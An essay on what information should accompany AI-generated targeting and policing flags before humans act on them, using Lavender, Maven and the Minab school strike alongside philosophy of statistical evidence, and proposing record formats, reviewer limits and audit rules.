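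Rubel, Castro and Pham describe the opposite danger in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. People launder their agency when they use a technology or process to obscure their own responsibility and let it stop others from demanding an account of what went wrong. The paper examines the use of risk scores in criminal sentencing, among other practices. A judge who says "the software rated him high risk" may be giving useful information or avoiding a question about the sentence.

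Elish warns against blaming an officer who had little real control, while Rubel and colleagues warn against letting the same officer, or the agency, use the software to avoid responsibility. An agency could even shift responsibility to both the software and the officer, by telling the person flagged that the score is final and telling a court that an officer made the decision. The US Department of Homeland Security comes close to this with its Hurricane Score, since it stresses the officer's role but does not allow individual appeals.

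Deciding between them depends on what each person knew and could have changed. Two of the Israeli officers who described Lavender make a useful comparison, although the military disputes much of their account. B. has a partial excuse because he followed a rushed procedure that others had approved. But he knew what the most common mistake was, and could have seen that his check would miss it. Another officer said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative, so he can hardly claim that he was only operating a system other people were responsible for.

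The commanders who approved the procedure can deserve most of the blame without making B. innocent, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to divide between them and these officers.

### Ninety gatecrashers in a hundred

Suppose an approver knows that 90 percent of a system's flags are right. That seems like a good reason to act on a flag, but a similar case has long troubled philosophers and lawyers. A hundred people are watching a match, and 90 of them climbed over the fence without paying, but nobody knows which 90. If police pick one spectator at random, there is a 90 percent chance that he is guilty, but most people think it would be wrong to punish him on that basis. This is puzzling because many of the same people would accept the testimony of a witness who was right 90 percent of the time.

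Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, discusses a murder case in which the odds of guilt are even higher. Tice and Simonson both want Summers dead and shoot at him independently. Tice fires 95 pellets, Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills Summers. The chance that it came from Tice's gun is 95 percent, but Thomson expects her readers to be uncomfortable about convicting Tice of murder.

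Thomson thinks the statistical evidence against Tice lacks a causal link to the fact it is supposed to prove. If a witness says a taxi looked red, the taxi's being red would explain why it looked that way. The number of pellets in Tice's gun has no such connection to whose pellet hit Summers. Thomson accepts that a witness may be less reliable than a statistic, but she argues that a jury relying on the number of pellets alone would be right only by luck, even if Tice did fire the fatal shot. She has "considerable sympathy" with the view that it is unjust to punish someone on that basis.

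Whether a flag passes Thomson's test depends on what the system found. Suppose it picked a man because he telephoned a militant commander shortly before each of four attacks. His being a fighter would explain the calls, so they are evidence about him in her sense, even though a computer found them and they may have been innocent. If it instead picked him because he is 24 and lives in a district where nine in ten young men have joined an armed group, his case is like the gatecrasher case. Both flags could come from lists that are 90 percent right, and an approver who sees only a name and a rating can't tell them apart.

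Another of Thomson's cases fits face recognition well. A witness sees a killer with a combination of four unusual features that only one man in ten million has, and a man called Mullins matches. Thomson supposes there are a billion men in the world, so about 100 of them fit the description, and on this evidence alone the chance that Mullins is the killer is 1 percent. The testimony is good evidence that the killer looks like Mullins, but it doesn't distinguish Mullins from the other 99. Detroit police had the same problem with the face match that led them to Robert Williams.

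Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) propose a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. They ask whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would probably not have held it if it were false. Someone who reads in a newspaper that their lottery ticket lost has a sensitive belief, because the newspaper would probably have printed different numbers if the ticket had won. Someone who is sure of losing only because the odds are long would have been just as sure with the winning ticket. The case against the spectator fails this test because it would be the same if he had paid.

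A flag can be stronger evidence than the stadium's numbers. Those numbers make every innocent spectator look guilty, whereas Lavender's reported error rate would still leave nearly all of Gaza's civilians off the list. But an approver has to ask how likely it is that this particular man would have been flagged if he were innocent. If he uses a phone that belonged to his militant brother, he might well have been flagged whether or not he was a fighter himself. To judge that, the approver needs to know what the flag is based on.

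Unlike Thomson, Enoch and colleagues don't think the law should value this kind of knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children to live under, one that convicts only on evidence that passes such tests and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They say choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. This argument supports B.'s preference for a statistical mechanism over a grieving soldier.

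Enoch and colleagues find a practical reason for courts to be wary of statistics. If police will punish every spectator because most of them are gatecrashers, a fan outside the stadium has no reason to buy a ticket. Chicago's heat list had this fault while nobody was recalculating its scores, because staying out of trouble could not lower them. In war, a civilian gains nothing by refusing to fight if his brother's old phone will get him killed anyway. But this argument is weak against a system that nearly always leaves civilians alone, so Enoch and colleagues' account could allow officials to act on a very accurate flag that Thomson's would reject.

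The two accounts agree more often in practice. Finding out when the man got his phone would provide the evidence about him in particular that Thomson wants, and would make the decision more accurate. The accounts conflict mainly when there is nothing left to check. Enoch and colleagues leave open whether blaming someone morally, as opposed to punishing them in court, requires sensitive evidence.

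### What about dogs and thermometers?

The strongest objection to this is that people rightly rely on many things they can't examine. A nurse trusts a thermometer without knowing how its sensor works. Police act on a dog's alert or an informant's tip, within limits courts have set. Few drivers or police officers could explain the chemistry of a breath test. If people insisted on understanding every source of evidence, they would have to ignore some of the best evidence.

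The objection is right about how the machine works. A thermometer's reading depends on this patient's temperature, and a dog's alert normally depends on a smell from this car. People can establish that by testing, without understanding the sensor or the dog's nose. Thomson's account allows for this, because she accepts that confidence in a causal link may rest on statistics. For example, the more often a witness mistakes other colours for red, the less anyone should rely on their report of a red taxi.

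An approver doesn't need to understand a random forest to trust its flag. The flag deserves the kind of trust we give a thermometer or a detection dog if it responds to something the flagged person did and someone has tested it on similar people in similar conditions. But a rating is harder to interpret than a temperature or a dog's alert. A rating of 83 might reflect a man's own phone calls, his cousin's calls or the street where he lives, and these support very different conclusions.

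People also treat instruments as fallible when a lot depends on them. A doctor who gets an alarming result from a quick test will often order a better one before operating. An informant's handler can ask how the informant knows. An approver who can't order another test, ask a question or look at the underlying records has less information than either of them, even if the AI's flag is as accurate as the test or the informant.

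### Watching, detaining and killing

How much an approver needs to know also depends on what will happen if the flag is wrong. Thomson makes a similar point about telling someone "I know". If you put chicken in the fridge this morning, it is fine to say you know it is there, but if a mistake would be terrible for the listener, you should get up and look. She compares the loss from relying on something false with the loss from failing to rely on something true.

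Suppose p is the chance that a flag is right, M is the harm from acting on a wrong flag, and O is the harm from ignoring a right one. Acting on a flag has the lower expected harm only if (1 − p)M is less than pO. If 90 percent of flags are right, M must be less than nine times O. The calculation leaves out Thomson's concern about luck, so meeting this condition is only a minimum requirement.

Watching a flagged man from the street for an afternoon is usually acceptable, because if the flag is wrong, he loses some privacy and the police waste a shift. Enoch and colleagues note that people rarely object to using statistics to decide where to send resources or what precautions to take. But watching can do more harm when it counts toward the next flag, as police stops could in Los Angeles.

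Detaining someone requires at least one fact about them that supports the accusation, because an innocent person may lose a job or home. A detained person can at least answer the accusation, and officers can use the time to check the story. The harm of a mistake grows with every day in custody, so evidence that justified holding someone for an hour may not justify holding them for a week.

Killing requires the strongest justification, since the victim can't correct a mistake. A defender of Lavender could reply that attacking a fighter is a precaution against future attacks, while the puzzle about gatecrashers concerns punishment. The law of war does treat precaution and punishment differently. But the precautions that people readily base on statistics, such as avoiding a deli with a bad record, do very little harm to the other party, while deliberate killing takes the victim's life even if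 it is called a precaution.

The size of the threat matters too. If a man is about to fire a rocket, waiting could lead to many deaths, though in that case his conduct is strong evidence against him. Most of the men on Lavender's list were reportedly junior members attacked at home. One of the officers defended the lack of checking by saying that a junior militant wasn't worth an intelligence officer's time. If so, leaving him alive while somebody checked would have risked little harm, which makes O small and the case for killing him on a 90 percent chance much weaker. Thousands of junior militants together may be a serious threat, but attacking thousands of them also multiplies the mistakes, so the balance between the two harms stays roughly the same.

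## What should accompany a flag at the least?

The minimum justification is the least information that must accompany a flag before anyone may act on it. An officer who will only watch a flagged man needs to know less than a commander who will have him killed, but both need to know something. An agency could require only proof that its system is usually right, or it could also require the sources behind each flag, with their dates. A stricter rule would require reasons specific to the case, which an approver can test before anyone acts and a reviewer can contest afterwards. An agency could even require a full explanation of the model.

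### Minab, Chicago and Gaza under each standard

Requiring only proven reliability would have made the most difference in Chicago. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the heat list, so a rule requiring tests first would have kept those scores off officers' dashboards. In Gaza, the army could have cited the check of several hundred names that officers described, but a Lavender approver would still have had only a rating. In Minab, an overall accuracy figure would have been useless, because a target database can be right about 99 sites in 100 and still list a school as a naval facility. Testing old entries separately might have helped, and the military had good reason to do so because some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder.

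Dated sources would have helped in all three cases. Nobody recalculated Chicago's scores for more than two years, and a date beside each one would have shown officers how old it was. Dates on phone records could have helped a Lavender approver notice that a phone had changed hands. In Minab, satellite images show the school and the base as one compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A reviewer who noticed that the database entry was older than the fence would have had a strong reason to check the target again.

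However, commanders may have known that the intelligence was old. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it directly contributed to the strike on the school. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. Bloomberg's sources later said Maven had not flagged the old intelligence. The two accounts could both be right if the warnings appeared in a program other than Maven.

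If CNN's sources are right, a rule that commanders must be shown a date is too weak when they are free to ignore it. The sources' account would also interest a prosecutor, because commanders who bypassed such a warning knew they were taking a risk, even though the warning did not tell them that the building was a school.

An approver can test the reasons for a flag only if they start with an exact claim. For the first Chicago list, the claim would have been that someone was at high risk of being shot, not of shooting anyone. For Lavender, it would have been that a man was a fighter, and an approver could then have noticed that the evidence showed only that he worked for the civil defence. In Minab, it would have been that the Revolutionary Guard was still using this building, and the list of sources would have contained nothing recent to support it.

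Someone also has to look for evidence against the claim. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so this search might not have taken long in Minab. The analyst's note from 2019 would have been harder to find.

A full explanation of the model would have added little in Minab, where the mistake was in a database entry. Los Angeles police could follow every step of LASER's points system, and police stops still added points that encouraged more stops. An explanation of Lavender might have revealed that, as one of the officers said, the army had trained it partly on civil defence workers. A commander deciding whether to adopt the system should know that, but an officer with dozens of names to clear in a day would find the phone records more useful.

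The minimum should therefore be reasons specific to the case, at least for any action more intrusive than watching someone from the street. An agency should test a system's reliability before using any of its flags, and give the explanation of the model to the people who buy and audit the system.

### One driver, two records

Suppose a country is fighting an armed group, and its police and army share a system for finding people who move weapons. The system flags Adam Sarr, an invented delivery driver, because cameras recorded his van outside a warehouse on two days when rifles arrived there. The police want to visit him at home and ask about it. The army is considering bombing the house. Their records on 9 April 2026 might look like this.

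| Entry | Police visit | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Sarr's van was at the warehouse on both days when rifles arrived. | Sarr is a fighter in the armed group, and he is the man now in the house. |
| Sources and dates | Camera images, 12 March and 2 April. Six calls from his phone to the warehouse's tenant, 1 March to 2 April. | The same, plus two sources on his role that do not depend on these or on each other. Staff have found none. |
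| Tested precision in similar cases | Of 120 drivers flagged last year, 84 had moved weapons (70%). | Nobody has tested how many flagged drivers are fighters. |
| Evidence against | Invoices for tiles delivered to the warehouse. Two other drivers use the van. | The same. Nobody who knows him has described him as a member. |
| Independent check | Sergeant Lind, who had no part in the flag, rang his employer on 8 April. Sarr drove the van on 12 March but not on 2 April. | Nobody outside the targeting unit has confirmed his role or identified the man in the house. |
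| Other people at risk | None expected. | His wife and two children live there. Last confirmed 30 March. |
| Expiry | 22 April, or sooner if new evidence arrives. | 48 hours after the last check of his role, or at once if observers lose sight of him. |
| Decision | Visit and ask questions. No search or arrest. | No strike. |

The police claim is about the van because the cameras recorded a van. If it had been about Sarr, officers would have gone to his door believing he had been at the warehouse on both days. ICE officers in Woodburn followed a van without confirming who was driving, and they might have checked if they had been given a record worded this carefully.

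The precision figure should come from flags of the same kind, made with the same version and threshold, in a similar area. Testers should check those flags against evidence the system did not have. With a sample of 120, the true figure could plausibly be from 62 to 78 percent. That is enough for a polite conversation on a doorstep, but the army can't use the same figure, because a driver who has moved weapons for money may not be a fighter.

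The two sources must be independent, so two reports based on the same camera images count as one. Israeli analysts reportedly had to meet a similar requirement for Lavender's predictions before the war. Human Rights Watch reports that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by relying on several intelligence sources, using teams to advise on the civilian environment, and confirming that a target was lawful before approving a strike. Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon targeting adviser, told The Intercept (2026) that using outdated imagery was common in operations, but that imagery and initial data on a target are "just the start".

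The entry on Sarr's family would have fitted a programme the Pentagon launched in 2022. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the programme called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Nobody can test that estimate, but a family's movements can change within hours, so a ten-day-old count of the people in a house is clearly inadequate.

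The expiry date should depend on how quickly the facts can change. A building may keep the same use for years, but a man may leave an armed group in a week and can leave a house in a minute. When an entry expires, the flag should lapse until somebody checks the entry again. A commander may occasionally need to act on an expired entry, but should then have to sign a statement of who is overriding the date and why. Signing such statements for hundreds of targets at once would be harder than clicking past a warning.

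Sarr's case is easy to refuse because the evidence against him is thin. If two informants who had never met each other had separately seen him fire on soldiers that week, and observers had followed him home from the fighting, the army's claim would be much stronger. The army would still need to know who else was in the house. The agency should keep the record exactly as the approver saw it, so that a reviewer can later contest the decision without relying on anyone's memory.

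### Secrecy, speed and paperwork

Armed forces can provide this record without naming their informants, though they will object that their sources are secret. The record does not have to go to Sarr, and an entry can describe just an informant's access to him and the date of their last contact. Courts that require the government to disclose the gist of a secret case already expect something similar. If an allied agency supplies only a conclusion, the approver should know that and count the conclusion as one source, however many reports repeat it.

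Secrecy can also deprive the military of information it needs. CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" interviews with service members involved in the Minab strike, so only a handful of officers could read them. Commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran might have learned from those interviews how to avoid another mistake.

A more serious objection is that a form with eight entries takes time to complete. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven in September 2026 with helping US forces strike so many targets in Iran so quickly, and called the results "magic on the battlefield". *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) quotes a statement by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wants to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military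 AI, and the form is one such barrier.

Having a second officer read each target's record would not require a very large staff. US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. At half an hour per record, the reading would take 171 hours a day, or about 22 people on eight-hour shifts. The first day, with about 1,000 targets, would have required 63 people. Maven has more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January 2026, although most of them presumably can't assess a target.

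Gathering the evidence takes much longer than reading it, and few people can do it. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. But analysts can do much of the work on fixed sites before a war starts. The Minab compound had been on file for years, so they could have identified the building before 28 February.

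The time objection is strongest when a target may soon be gone. Soldiers under fire can't fill in a form, but they rarely need one, because they can see who is shooting at them. In other cases, such as when a commander appears in the open for ten minutes, insisting on a check may let a real enemy escape, and any minimum worth having will sometimes have this result.

In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) accepts that Western militaries can't keep their current model of oversight at machine speed, but argues that they should redesign oversight instead of abandoning it. He wants allied governments to agree now which judgments should stay human, and to use the same technology to improve oversight. Software could, for example, collect and date the sources for a record while a person tests the claim. He also points out that under British targeting doctrine, a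 legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A record like Sarr's gives both advisers facts to work with, but those facts can't settle whether forces should strike, because even a lawful attack on a real fighter may turn a neighbourhood against the army that carried it out.

People filling in the form may also resort to boilerplate. An officer with 40 records to complete might paste "activity consistent with weapons trafficking" into all of them, and a language model could write 40 different versions of the same sentence. No form can stop this entirely, but it is easier to catch if the entries are specific claims that could be proved false. Anyone can ask Sarr's employer whether Sergeant Lind rang on 8 April, whereas "consistent with weapons trafficking" is too vague to check.

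Better documentation may make approvers trust wrong flags more, as some experiments with explanations have found. Requiring evidence against the claim should reduce this danger, and so should showing the documents themselves instead of a persuasive summary. But an agency should still test its own form by mixing files it knows are wrong into reviewers' work. Suppose reviewers reject 60 out of 100 such files when they see a bare flag, but only 45 when they see the full record. The agency would then need to redesign the record, because it makes reviewers worse at catching mistakes. An army should run this test only in exercises, where nobody can attack a planted target.

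### Rules for the agency

A good record is little use to a reviewer who has 20 seconds to read it. An agency can prevent this by working out how long a proper check takes and limiting the number of flags per reviewer accordingly. If a check takes 20 minutes and a reviewer can concentrate on this work for six hours a day, the limit is 18 flags a day. Flags above the limit should wait or lapse. Managers who object to losing good leads can raise the threshold for flagging or hire more reviewers. Without a limit, they can increase the number of flags with no apparent downside, while reviewers keep up by reading less.

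Accepting a flag should take as much paperwork as rejecting it, but with the Home Office's IPIC tool it does not. A supervisor's signature should be required for both or for neither.

The agency should also have someone recheck a random sample of approved flags, using evidence that the first approver did not have. If 10 percent of approved flags are wrong, a sample of 30 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one. If only 2 percent are wrong, a similar chance requires a sample of about 150. These figures assume that the second reviewer recognises a wrong flag, so sampling works best for police visits, where officers can go back and ask questions. For strikes, the recheck has to happen before the attack to save anyone. A sample of rejected flags would also show whether approvers were rejecting good flags out of excessive caution.

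Investigators need logs of what the approver saw, which files they opened, which software version was running, and who bypassed each warning. Such logs could settle whether CNN's sources were right about Minab. Several bills in the US Senate would require some form of record-keeping. Senator Mark Kelly's would make the military keep records of targeting decisions, and Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. But Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds that the bills give comparatively little guidance on what information the military must keep to reconstruct a decision.

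Somebody independent also has to read the logs. Within a week of the Minab strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources said nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage and that the two could not run together. One of the sources disagreed, and suspected that leaders were wary of the agency because its earlier assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump. The agency's director lost his job after that assessment.

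*America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, objects that when an attack causes grave civilian harm, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. An automatic audit would be a clear improvement, because it would not depend on commanders choosing to investigate themselves. Few governments would agree to pause a whole campaign in the middle of a war, but a narrower pause is more realistic. After Minab, it could have covered every target whose entry was as old as the school's.

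### What official texts require

None of the main official texts on military AI requires anything as specific as Sarr's record. The best known, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised January 2023), requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with testing and training. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it does not apply to a program that suggests a target for a person to approve. In *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026), addressed to the congressional armed services committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that federal law did not clearly prevent AI-enabled weapons from killing people without real human control.

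A requirement for human judgment might not have saved the school. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, a human did approve the strike, but without the information needed to judge the target.

Congress has been considering going further in the annual defence bill. According to Just Security, section 1524 of the House version, as it stood in mid-2026, would extend the directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, which would include Maven. The updated directive would have to address human responsibility, testing, training, traceability and auditing. Section 1647 of the Senate version would sort systems into two levels of risk, set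 up a repository of failures, and require commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The Senate bill also provides for training people to question and override a system's output.

These would be useful rules, but Just Security notes that the proposals leave open how much time, information and independence a person needs. An officer could be fully trained to override a rating and still lack the facts to decide whether to do it. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand comes closer to addressing the problem in Minab, because it would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to people for additional review. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would have let the defense secretary waive a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances, if their error rate was no higher than a human operator's. That waiver would have come close to treating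 proven reliability alone as sufficient, and the Senate's defense bill left it out. The House and Senate usually vote on a compromise text in December or January, so any of these provisions may change or be dropped.

Congress also heard from critics on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The commission investigates human rights but can't pass legislation, so the defence bill matters more.

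In 2021, NATO members adopted principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability, accountability, and "explainability and traceability". Traceability is the most relevant to an approver, because it could mean being able to follow a flag back to its sources. But the principles are general, and a member could satisfy them by documenting the model well while giving the approver only a score.

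More than 50 states support the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems. It calls for data sources and documentation that defence personnel can audit, rigorous testing for clearly defined uses, and training to reduce automation bias. A state that followed it would have much of what a good minimum justification needs. However, the declaration is not legally binding, and it doesn't specify what an approver must see about the person or building flagged.

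Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states to adopt binding rules that prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, prohibit those designed to target people, and restrict the rest. It advises that decision-support software should help people reach their own judgments rather than replace those judgments.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The expert group handling the talks works by consensus and was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Its draft text concerns weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so a treaty on those terms would not cover Lavender or Maven as long as a person approved each attack. The UN also held informal exchanges on military AI more broadly in June 2026. Human Rights Watch stressed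 in its briefing for them, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), that AI was already becoming part of decisions about whom to target and how to weigh harm to civilians. Those exchanges are the more natural place to agree on what should accompany a flag, but they were not treaty negotiations.

### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command has made the most concrete reforms. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a September article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building's use is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence and tightened the procedures for reviewing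 and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

These changes address some of the right problems, since a program that compares sources could have found the conflict between a naval facility and a playground. But Maven can't correct the military's official target databases, so a wrong entry may remain after an analyst has noticed it and could mislead the next person who uses the database without Maven. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry about deadly mistakes from outdated intelligence. The changes also seem better suited to buildings than to people, because a school has a sign, a website and a playground, but little in public sources would show that a man had inherited his brother's phone.

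The stricter review of planned targets may be the most valuable reform, depending on what happens when a reviewer finds a problem. If CNN's sources are right, the military already had warnings about old intelligence in February, and commanders in a hurry proceeded despite them. Commanders could do the same with Maven's new alerts unless a strike has to wait until someone confirms what the building is.
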